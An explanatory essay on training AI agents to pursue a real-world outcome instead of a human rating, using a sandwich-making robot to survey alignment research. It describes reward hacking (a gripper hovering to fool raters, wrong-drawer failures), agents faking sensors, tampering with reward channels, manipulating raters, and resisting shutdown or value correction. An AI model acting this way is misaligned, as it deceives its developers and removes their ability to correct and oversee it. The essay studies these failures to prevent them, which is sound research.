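# Training AI agents to value a real-world task itself rather than a proxy for it

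## Why a human rating of a physical outcome is only a proxy

"Generalizable environmental goals" is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what their developers intend. An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world, such as there being a sandwich in the room. Developers can rarely train a system directly on the state of the world, so they train it on a measurement, often a person's rating, which can be good even when the goal has not been met. The problem is how to train a system to pursue the outcome itself, and to keep pursuing it after the system gains other ways to get good measurements. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed the problem among eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group in Berkeley.

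MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk Jessica Taylor gave to a general audience, illustrates the problem with a robot in a room full of sandwich ingredients. The robot carries out a series of movements while a person watches and rates how close it came to making a sandwich. The rating sets the robot's reward.

Robots can now do the physical part. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot making a peanut butter sandwich, including scooping the butter and spreading it with a knife. The robot learned from data the company gathered for the task, without any ratings. Across all the household tasks in the demonstration, the average success rate was 52%. But the company also trains robots on human judgments of success, in a way similar to Taylor's example.

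### What training on a rating does

Taylor's robot learns by reinforcement learning. The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each step it receives percepts, which are all its inputs, including camera images and a number called the reward, and outputs an action. Its policy is the rule that turns percepts into actions, usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm makes an update, adjusting the parameters to make behaviour that preceded high reward more likely and behaviour that preceded low reward less likely. Some agents also have a world-model, an internal representation of how the world is and how actions change it, which they can use to predict where an action would lead.

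In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is one attempt (a sequence of percepts and actions) and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. No term in this formula stands for the sandwich. A sandwich affects training only as far as it changes $r_t$.

In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained Physical Intelligence's robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward $r_t$ at the last step, which is 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. The reward for every earlier step is −1. An attempt that takes 300 steps before its last one and is labeled a success therefore totals −300, a faster success totals more, and a failure totals far less. On some of the hardest tasks, this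 method more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour. But the label is a human judgment, and if a person labels a failed attempt a success, it gets the same total reward as a real success of the same length and leads to the same update.

### From the sandwich to the reward number

Several physical events lie between the sandwich and the policy update. Light reflects off the sandwich and reaches a camera or an eye. The rater comes to believe there is a sandwich and presses a button. A wire carries the signal to a computer, which stores a number that the training algorithm uses to update the policy. Each event normally happens because of the one before it, but can also happen without it.

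Anything with the right surface, such as a good wax model, reflects the same light as a sandwich. The same light can also reach the camera with no object on the plate. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that holds a realistic printed picture of a sandwich in front of the lens and, in case the developers have added a scale, puts a rock of the right weight on it. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, uses a television screen instead of a picture.

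The link from image to belief can fail with no fake at all, and here there is a real case from the early days of training on human feedback. The method was that of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward model, a neural network $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour, so that its totals would predict the people's choices:

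$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}.$$

The policy learned from this model's output. About 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes one of these experiments, in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its gripper in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video even though the gripper held nothing. The camera recorded the scene correctly, but the flat image gave the raters too little information about depth to judge the grasp. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. Nothing in the account suggests that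 the gripper policy represented the raters or their beliefs. Updates favoured whatever movements came before good ratings, including hovering in front of the object.

The instructions to raters in the simulated robotics tasks included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This is sensible advice for getting consistent answers, but it deliberately makes the rating a judgment about a clip. The reward model adds another step between the physical outcome and the reward, because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the model predicted their judgments to supply the reward for the rest. Such predictions can fail when the agent's behaviour differs from what people saw. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without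 ever scoring, which produced endless volleys.

Since then developers have begun to replace the human rater with a model that looks at the images and scores the attempt. This makes ratings cheaper, but the score is still a judgment of images rather than a direct measure of the outcome. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about physical scenes. In one video the robot ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, and the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another the robot pulled a drawer open, but the model gave it only 2 out of 5. A person looking at the same footage easily catches such errors.

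*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on scores like these. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores an attempt from eight video frames. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed to do so and pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. In a control, the same training used the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Success then rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

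The effect carried over to a physical arm. Over 120 trials for each condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Policies from the control training opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials. The samples are small, and the margin of error on the difference in wrong-drawer failures is about ten percentage points either way, but the result agrees with the simulation.

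One might expect this only if the model preferred the wrong drawer to the right one. It did not. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, because most attempts achieved little and scored low. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards a high score and penalises departure from the starting policy. Let $p(c)$ be the share of attempts with outcome $c$, and let $1/\beta$ be the strength of the optimisation. When optimisation is weak,

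$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

Training makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the policy's current average. For successes the difference is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32, and for wrong-drawer failures it is 0.61 − 0.32 = 0.29, so both grow at nearly the same relative rate. A fake sandwich would also spread if it looked better than the robot's average result, even if it looked worse than a real sandwich. The formula is a first approximation for this kind of training, which also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed, but it predicted the right direction of change in every study it was applied to.

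This kind of failure is easy to miss because real success went up, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. The control condition was possible because a simulator stores each drawer's position as a variable that training can read. A real kitchen has no such variable, which is why people use ratings.

The remaining links can fail in cruder ways. A rater can press the button without believing there is a sandwich, because the system has manipulated or threatened them, or the robot can press the button itself. Taylor points out that in the formalism of reinforcement learning, the best action for a sufficiently capable agent is to take the button from the person and press it. The computer can also receive a reward without a press if someone, or the agent, alters the wiring between it and the button. A process with write access to the computer could change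 the stored reward, or the policy's parameters, without any signal on the wire. Tampering means getting reward in any of these ways, by interfering with the rater, the sensors or the reward channel. The drawer policies only moved a robot arm in front of a camera, and a rater misjudged the result, so they did not tamper. To tamper with a button or a wire, an agent must also be able to reach it, and must either stumble on the right action or have a world-model good enough to predict what the action would do.

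### The problem as Taylor and colleagues stated it

Taylor and colleagues argue that better training data can still leave the goal ambiguous. In their example, the goal is to put food in a room. People place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings good for food and bad for anything else. Every example fits both "there is food in the room" and "the camera, the scale and the person all indicate food". These descriptions differ only when all three indicators are wrong at once. The training data contain no such case with a correct label, because if the developers could recognise one and label it bad, it would not have fooled the person.

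More sensors would help for a while. A second camera to the side would have exposed the gripper. But each new sensor still leaves the fakes that fool the whole set, and a more capable system can find more of them. Taylor and colleagues therefore doubt that the strategy scales. They wanted a system that would give a low score to the plan "fool all sensors at once" even if it had found a way to carry it out. One approach they sketched was to measure how close the world is to a state that certainly contains a sandwich.

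They also consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. By that standard, the white lines in the grasping task were a good repair but not a solution, since they removed only one particular trick. The standard is strict because a more capable system can produce a worse result. A program that learns a video game from its score will play the game as intended until it finds a glitch that yields more points, and a better learner finds the glitch sooner.

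In the 2017 version, Taylor asks whether we can train systems that keep getting better at producing a sandwich as their abilities grow, "without ever reaching a tipping point" at which they have an incentive to do something else. The tipping point comes when another way to get the reward becomes easier than the task. A weak robot has no such alternative, or can't find one, so for that robot the rating is a good stand-in for the sandwich. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a system will behave past the tipping point.

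Training a robot to value having a real sandwich in the room, rather than a proxy for one, would still leave other problems open, which MIRI treats separately. The robot might make a real sandwich that is poisonous or too small to eat. It might also get in the way of anyone who could switch it off, because doing so raises the chance of a real sandwich from 99.9% to 99.9999%.

### A toy problem

Arbital proposes a small test to isolate the tipping point, though nobody had run it when the proposal was written. The original test uses an apricot on a plate, but the sandwich can be used instead.

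The environment at time $t$ consists of latent variables $E_{1,t}, \dots, E_{n,t}$, which the agent never observes and has to infer from what it perceives. The first, $E_{1,t}$, is 1 if there is a real sandwich on the plate and 0 if not. The agent's main percept, $S_t$, represents the camera image and depends on the environment in a complicated way. The agent takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$, a simple percept that depends on the environment and the action. The environment at the next step depends on the current environment and $A_t$.

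In phase one the experimenter restricts the agent's actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for example, the experimenter might clip each number to the range from 0 to 0.5. The agent can then affect only the variables $E_1$ to $E_m$. The others, $E_{m+1}$ to $E_n$, stay at zero. These might represent facts like "there is a wax sandwich on the plate" or "the robot is holding the button". While they are zero, $R_t = E_{1,t}$, so the agent gets reward exactly when there is a sandwich.

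In phase two, the experimenter widens the range so that the agent can also change the previously frozen variables. Some settings of those variables produce reward while $E_1$ is 0, and do so more easily than a sandwich does.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Say that in phase one the agent makes a real sandwich, and earns the reward, on 80% of its tries. In phase two a fake becomes available that earns the reward on 95% of tries. If the agent fakes on a fraction $f$ of its tries and does honest work on the rest, at its old rate of success, then

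$$\text{reward rate} = 0.80(1-f) + 0.95f = 0.80 + 0.15f, \qquad \text{sandwich rate} = 0.80(1-f).$$

If the agent switches from making a sandwich to faking one in ten of every hundred tries, it earns 1.5 more rewards on average but makes eight fewer sandwiches. Training on the reward therefore pushes $f$, the fraction of tries that are faked, towards 1, where the agent is rewarded 95% of the time and makes no sandwiches. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

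The table compares that agent with two others, again with invented figures.

| Behaviour in phase two | Reward rate | Real sandwiches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the fake | 95% | 0% | Fails |
| Carries on exactly as in phase one | 80% | 80% | Fails |
| Uses the wider range to make sandwiches more reliably | 90% | 90% | Passes |

The second agent does no harm, but Arbital rules it out, because otherwise a developer could pass the test by switching off learning at the end of phase one. To pass, an agent must produce more real sandwiches as its range of action grows. With these figures, the passing agent earns less reward than the one that fakes, so any training that continues on $R$ in phase two will favor the faking agent.

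At some point in training, the agent's actions must also be able to interfere with every sensor. Suppose the experimenter leaves a small camera above the plate whose view no action can block or fake, so that one component of the percept, $S_1$, always matches $E_1$. An agent might then pass while pursuing only a certain picture on that camera. It would make real sandwiches only because the experimenter had made the link between picture and plate unbreakable, and in the physical world a capable enough agent could put a screen in front of any camera. The same condition applies to an extra channel $Q$ that reports whether anyone has interfered with $R$. The experimenter can use $Q$ for a time, for instance to train the agent against tampering, but the agent must later be able to interfere with $Q$ too.

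Arbital predicts that an agent trained by current methods will switch to the easier sources of reward in phase two. The agent might find the fake by accident, after which the updates would make faking more common, as they did with the wrong drawer. Or it might already be choosing its actions by predicted reward at the end of phase one, in which case it could switch without further training, as soon as its world-model showed that the fake would bring more reward. An agent that chose its actions by whether they lead to a sandwich would not switch in this second way. In phase one, though, both agents would make the same movements and get the same reward on 80% of their tries, and their reward records would look the same.

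## The view that a capable learner will come to pursue the rating

Several researchers have argued that a capable enough learner will eventually choose its actions by the reward it predicts rather than by whether they accomplish the task, such as making a sandwich.

### Reward as the goal by definition

The shortest argument comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, who held that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. At each step, such an agent picks the action

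$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \mid h_{<t},\, a\big],$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has perceived and done so far. The rewards in the brackets are percepts, so the fake sandwich of the toy problem beats a real one. A long history of honest sandwich-making does not change this, because the past enters the rule only as evidence about which actions bring reward. Dewey concluded that advanced systems of this sort would often work at cross-purposes to people, and proposed agents that learn what to value instead.

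The reward hypothesis, an old idea in reinforcement learning, holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces it to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's dogmas and ask for a more nuanced version. But even if Sutton is right, the hypothesis is about what rewards can express, so it does not follow that a robot trained on button presses has button presses as its goal.

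Dewey's charge is true of any agent that actually computes the rule above. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* accepts the charge for agents like this, but adds that they may never become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so cannot protect or improve their own hardware.

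Physical Intelligence's robots use neural networks as their policies, and these networks do not compute the rule. The definition of a neural network does not specify what it pursues, so anyone who claims that a network will come to pursue the reward has to show that learning leads it to do so.

### Why "button" predicts the labels better than "sandwich"

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI bases an argument about learning on the example of a system being trained to recognize a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of the system's camera, and a second person, the rater, presses a button on seeing the right one. The button presses are the labels, and the system has to work out what the positive cases have in common.

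A causal chain runs from the sandwich through the rater to the button. The developers mean the sandwich at its start, but the labels record the button press at its end. As in Taylor and colleagues' food example, several concepts fit the data, here "sandwich", "thing the rater takes for a sandwich" and "whatever presses the button". A concept nearer the button predicts the labels at least as well as one further back. If sandwiches cause presses, "whatever presses the button" covers them along with any other cause. Yudkowsky imagines the rater slipping on a banana peel on the control room floor and labelling a scarf as a positive case. The peel explains that label better than any fact about sandwiches could.

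Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take a learner that judges a hypothesis $h$ by simplicity and fit, choosing the one with the smallest total

$$L(h) + L(\text{labels} \mid h).$$

The first term is the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis down, and the second is the number it takes to write down the labels with the help of the hypothesis. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and ten of them are wrong. The hypothesis "sandwich, plus random error 1% of the time" leaves the learner to encode which labels are wrong, at a cost of

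$$1000 \times H(0.01) = 1000\left(0.01\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.01} + 0.99\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.99}\right) \approx 81 \text{ bits}.$$

Listing which ten of a thousand labels are wrong takes about 81 bits. A hypothesis that models the rater and predicts all ten errors needs no extra bits to encode the labels, so its total description is shorter if modeling the rater adds fewer than 81 bits.

Each bit of difference doubles the odds. If the rater model takes 60 extra bits, a learner that weighs hypotheses this way favours the rater model by nearly two million to one. If it takes 100, the learner favours "sandwich" by about 600,000 to one.

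More data of the same quality favors the rater model over "sandwich". With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, encoding the errors under "sandwich" takes 808 bits, while the rater model stays the same length. A rater model that needs 500 extra bits gives a shorter total description than "sandwich" after roughly 6,200 labels. Better labels delay this. If the raters are wrong once in a thousand times, the same model needs about 44,000 labels. With perfect labels the rater model has no advantage, and the simpler hypothesis gives the shorter description however many labels there are.

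The errors also have to be predictable. If the rater model predicts only five of the ten errors, it saves about 35 bits instead of 81, and if the errors are random, it saves nothing. But many rating errors have a pattern. For example, the gripper in front of the camera would have fooled OpenAI's raters again the next day.

Collecting more labels does not by itself lead a learner that picks hypotheses by fit and simplicity to choose "sandwich". It is less clear how far this applies to a neural network. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI can serve as an idealisation of large networks' bias towards simplicity. That gives the calculation some relevance, but 81 bits is a small margin. The length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to write it, and nobody knows how long "sandwich" and "what fools the rater" are in the terms natural to a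 given network. Training also changes one network gradually, without comparing finished hypotheses.

Predicting labels is also different from having a goal. The calculation applies most directly to a reward model like that of Christiano and colleagues, which only predicts people's judgments. A policy outputs actions, and it could predict the rater's mistakes very well while still aiming to make a sandwich, much as a cook can know which dishes a critic overrates without wanting to cook them.

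### Why the trouble may come late

Yudkowsky points out that the system may understand sandwiches long before it understands people. Until it understands people, it cannot use the rater's psychology to predict ratings, so "sandwich" is the best concept it has. Once it understands them well enough, it can use a concept based on the rater's psychology, which fits the ratings better.

In the example, this means the rater model takes fewer extra bits to describe. Suppose an early system would need 500 extra bits to describe the rater, because it would have to model eyes, beliefs and hands from scratch. "Sandwich" is then far more probable. A later system already has these in its world-model because it needs them to work around people. It can specify "what this person takes for a sandwich" in 40 extra bits. With the same 1,000 labels, the rater model is now favoured by 41 bits, or about two trillion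 to one, although the robot's past behaviour has not changed.

This makes testing hard, because a developer could thoroughly check the early system, correctly conclude that it had learned "sandwich", and still be wrong about its successor.

One remedy Yudkowsky considers is a conservative system that would copy the positive examples as closely as possible, perhaps fetching the same brand of sandwich from the same shop. Another is to forbid the learned concept from passing through the rater or the button. But the learner could still model the rater indirectly. It might arrive at a very complicated set of physical properties that an object on the plate must have, which are in fact the properties that convince the rater. Yudkowsky thinks machine learning might handle this, for instance by capping the complexity of the concept once the system has learned it well enough.

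### Why the agent's own experiments favour the button

Perfect labels would remove the 81 bits, but an agent that acts in the world can generate new cases. If it is unsure whether the labels are about sandwiches or about the button, it can test this by pressing the button while the plate is empty. The label comes back positive. Yudkowsky observes that the agent has then interfered with the channel that was supposed to tell it what people meant.

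An agent might start out favouring the hypothesis "sandwich, plus 1% random error" over the button hypothesis by a million to one. If it presses the button itself without making a sandwich, the first hypothesis gives a positive label a probability of 1%, while the button hypothesis gives it nearly 100%. Each positive label from such a test therefore shifts the odds about a hundredfold towards the button hypothesis. After three, the hypotheses are about level, and after four the button hypothesis is ahead by about a hundred to one. A wax sandwich that fools the rater gives the same results.

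If a developer adds a second person to watch the first and cancel false labels, that person also becomes part of the chain, and the agent can fool or bypass them too. Asking people which concept they meant is safer than experimenting, as long as the agent asks before it interferes.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, base a general argument on this kind of experiment. To rule out bad ratings, they imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. For the sandwich robot, the box would show 1 when there is a sandwich in the room and 0 otherwise.

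At least two world-models then explain all the rewards so far. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera sees. Their predictions differ only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a 1 on it. When the agent tries this, the reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong. The result would be the same however accurate the box was. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people.

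The argument rests on six assumptions, which Michael Cohen goes through in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The table applies them to the sandwich robot.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | For the sandwich robot | A case where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of reward, at least as well as people do | It considers that reward may depend on the camera image | A narrow task that needs no reasoning about what to achieve |
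| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It will pay a little to learn which model is right | An agent designed to be pessimistic about anything new |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distal model | It does not dismiss the camera model at the outset | A chess program |
| 4. Testing the models costs little | Covering the camera for one try loses at most one sandwich | An agent that looks only a few steps ahead |
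| 5. With enough possible actions, it is probably possible to gain lasting control of the reward | Some plan keeps the paper in place for good | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6. It can probably beat a weaker agent in a contest that it is possible to win | People fail to remove the paper | An agent no more capable than people |

The first four assumptions lead to tampering, and the last two make it catastrophic. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera. The agent then has a reason to stop anyone from removing the photograph. It can always use more energy to protect its sensors, even against a comet, and it eventually leaves people without the energy to grow food. Cohen grants in the interview that an agent convinced of the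 distal model might also seek power, to make sure things go well. Assumptions five and six are therefore less specific to proxies than the other four.

### Which assumptions carry the argument

The third and fourth assumptions work together, as some more invented numbers show. Suppose that testing the camera model uses up one try, which would otherwise bring an expected reward of 0.80, and that if the model is right, faking would bring in 0.95 per try afterwards, a gain of 0.15. If the robot gives the camera model a 1% chance of being right, the test adds an expected $0.01 \times 0.15 = 0.0015$ to each later try, and makes up for the lost reward after about 530 tries. The test is therefore worthwhile for a robot that cares about the next thousand tries, but not for one that cares about only the next ten. If the robot starts out giving the camera model one chance in a million, it would have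 to look ahead more than five million tries for the test to be worthwhile.

Cohen thinks a chess program is in the last position. The model "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer simulating a chess game and a memory cell that records the result. The program would also find it hard to experiment on the outside world by moving pawns. The sandwich robot is much closer to the case Cohen and colleagues worry about. It needs a model of cameras, objects and people to do its job, so the proximal model adds little complexity, and its arm can reach the camera lens.

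The interviewers suggest that developers could restore the bias by punishing the robot whenever something covers the camera. Cohen answers that the proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the correction button", which fits the new data as well as the distal model does. The revised model is a little more complex, though, and Cohen leaves open whether many such corrections could make it too complex for the agent to consider.

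The argument also assumes an idealised agent that treats some of its observations as information about its goal. If reward is evidence about what the agent should pursue, and the agent keeps learning from it, then the agent has reason to work out what the reward depends on. A policy trained on rewards may not use them this way. In many systems, the reward goes to the training algorithm and the policy never receives it as an input.

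### Replies and designs that avoid the conclusion

Part of the published response concerns agents to which the argument does not apply. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes design principles under which an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward. It is compatible with the later paper, which Hutter also co-wrote, because that paper is about what happens when nobody takes such measures.

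Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already proposed an agent that violates the fifth assumption. In the interview, Cohen describes sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it. The agent cares only about rewards it gets before the door opens. Given a formal assumption, the 2021 paper proves that the agent eventually learns that affecting the outside world brings it no reward, so it has no reason to try. It could still manipulate the person in the room into giving undeserved rewards. The design limits the damage an agent can do by pursuing a rating, but the rating is still the agent's goal.

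Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 design breaks the second assumption. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If $L = 100$, for example, the sandwich robot might believe that covering the camera would raise its reward from 0.80 to 0.95, but with a probability $q$ of getting $-100$ instead. The expected reward is then $0.95(1-q) - 100q$, which exceeds 0.80 only if $q$ is below about 0.15%. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another AI system, when its expected value falls too low. It also hands over control at random, less and less often over time.

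Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. They also prove that the agent's own optimising never causes certain kinds of simple, recognisable event before a mentor has done so. If covering the camera is such an event and no mentor ever does it, the robot won't either. The same caution would apply to new ways of making real sandwiches, so in phase two of the toy problem the agent might need a mentor to show it how to use its wider range of actions. Like AIXI, on which it is based, the ideal agent can't be run on any computer.

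Cohen found another exception after the 2022 paper came out. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen notes that the argument only holds if the agent can run the test. An agent that knows it will never see another reward cannot run it, so it keeps some belief in both models and acts on a weighted average of them. If it is capable enough, it will both cover the camera with a 1 and work to raise the number on the box. Such a robot would make sandwiches and also tamper. The drawback, according to Cohen, is that the agent loses flexibility in refining its understanding of the goal.

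Another objection, from the interviewers at Hear This Idea, is that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people set out to maximise it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and works only through lives that people actually live. It has had no time, for example, to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good world-model can generate imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, and correct the policy in each. This is a good reason to expect future training to select for reward more thoroughly than evolution selected for offspring. It applies to tampering only if the imagined situations include successful tampering and the algorithm scores it as a success.

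Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, claims that a trained agent does not aim at reward. Cohen responds by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out quickly from the score what counts as success. Cohen doubts that any agent could become far better than people at getting reward in such varied settings without trying to get it.

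The example is convincing for agents that must discover their task as they go. It shows that they need to pay attention to some observation that carries information about the goal, which they could fake. But a person who learns a new game from its score does not usually regard editing the score as winning. A robot whose task has always been to make sandwiches has even less need to consult its reward, and could become very good at the job without ever investigating where the reward comes from.

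## The view that rewards shape values and need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, whom Cohen was answering, argues that training on rewards is unlikely to produce an agent that cares mainly about reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing it without reward. The sandwich robot would be one if it reliably chose a button press and an empty plate over a sandwich that nobody rated.

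The argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly from the rewards its actions bring. Turner accepts that AIXI would, by definition, pursue reward, but doubts that trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve.

### What a reward does to a policy

In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, one attempt changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

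where $\alpha$ is the step size, $R$ is the attempt's total reward, and $h_t$ is everything the robot has perceived up to step $t$. The gradient points in the direction that makes the robot's actual movements more likely. The reward only sets how far the parameters move that way, or moves them backwards if it is negative. Nothing in the rule requires the network to represent $R$.

Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward also strengthens the thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", but only if the person had that thought and acted on it.

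A robot could come to value sandwiches in the same way. Suppose its network already has features that respond to bread, fillings and finished sandwiches, and the robot has some tendency to reach for them. When it succeeds in making a sandwich, the training update strengthens the links from those features to the movements that followed. Kitchens and plates vary between attempts, but every success produces a sandwich, so the sandwich feature gains influence over more and more decisions. Turner calls such a learned influence a shard. Once the robot can plan, this shard favours plans that the robot expects to end with a sandwich.

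Now suppose the robot discovers that the rater's button drives the updates. It can predict that pressing the button itself would produce no sandwich, and that the update would make it press buttons more often and so make fewer sandwiches in future. The robot judges plans by the sandwiches they lead to, so it doesn't press the button. Turner thinks the same reasoning would protect most values a robot might have.

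Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that an agent that declines to press the button for reward would probably still want control of it, to stop anyone from changing its values. If it got control, the robot would go on making real sandwiches, but its developers could no longer correct it.

### Whether the robot ever tries the fake

One objection is that training selects for policies that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects.

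This is correct when reward and sandwiches occur together. But in phase two of the toy problem, the fake earns reward more often than honest work does. If the robot samples the fake often enough, the updates will favour the fake, whatever the robot valued before. Turner's argument therefore holds only if the robot avoids the fake from the start.

Turner expects this because the theorems that guarantee a learner will find the policy with the highest reward rely on conditions that fail in the real world. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so sensible robots will not explore that way. People can likewise avoid addiction by never trying a drug.

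The protection this gives depends on how likely an accident is. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of bumping the button on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of doing so in 100,000 attempts and is almost certain to in ten million. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

An agent might decline to press a reward button because it foresees how the resulting update would change it, but many ways of faking success need no special equipment. Luo and colleagues' simulated robot was already opening the wrong drawer before it trained on the scores, and OpenAI's gripper only had to hover in front of a camera. Nothing suggests that either policy could foresee such a change, so neither could decline for that reason.

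### Forming the value early

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) turns the argument into a training recipe. Turner uses the example of an AI that makes diamonds, and stresses that many of the details are invented and only the general template is meant to work. The recipe has five steps when applied to sandwiches.

1. Train a large network to predict images and other data, then to imitate people at work in a simulation, some of whom fetch sandwiches because they want them. The network acquires a concept of a sandwich before it gets any reward.
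2. Put the network in a robot and reward it for approaching sandwiches it can plainly see.
3. Swap in other objects and penalise the robot for approaching them. Turner's list for diamonds includes a sapphire, a shiny white object and five chairs. For sandwiches it might include a wax model, a printed picture and a rock of the right weight.
4. Set harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, that all end with a sandwich.
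5. Let the robot become capable enough to understand its own training. By then it should value sandwiches and want to go on valuing them.

The order matters for two reasons. In step 3, the robot does not yet know that anyone is training it, so its behaviour shows what motivates it. It cannot be avoiding the wax model merely to keep its developers from changing its values. In step 4, the sandwich concept already guides the robot to its rewards, so a competing concept that would produce the same behaviour would improve the robot's performance little. Turner describes this as gradient starvation, in which the competing concept gets almost none of the updates it would need to replace the sandwich concept.

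Turner expects the robot to pick up other values, including weak ones for reward and human approval. Occasional, haphazard mistakes by the developers would do little harm. If they accidentally reward the robot while it is near a wall, it may learn a slight tendency to turn around near walls. But a rater who is fooled by the same wax model every time would keep strengthening the same wrong behaviour.

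Penalising look-alikes in step 3 does not remove the ambiguity that Taylor and colleagues described, because developers can only penalise the ones they recognise. Turner relies on the network's existing concepts to resolve it. If "sandwich" is a strong feature in the network and separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, the updates should attach to it without anyone having to define a sandwich exactly. This is plausible for a robot that must look at bread to handle it, but less so for a network that has also learned a great deal about people, because "something a person would accept as a sandwich" separates the same cases.

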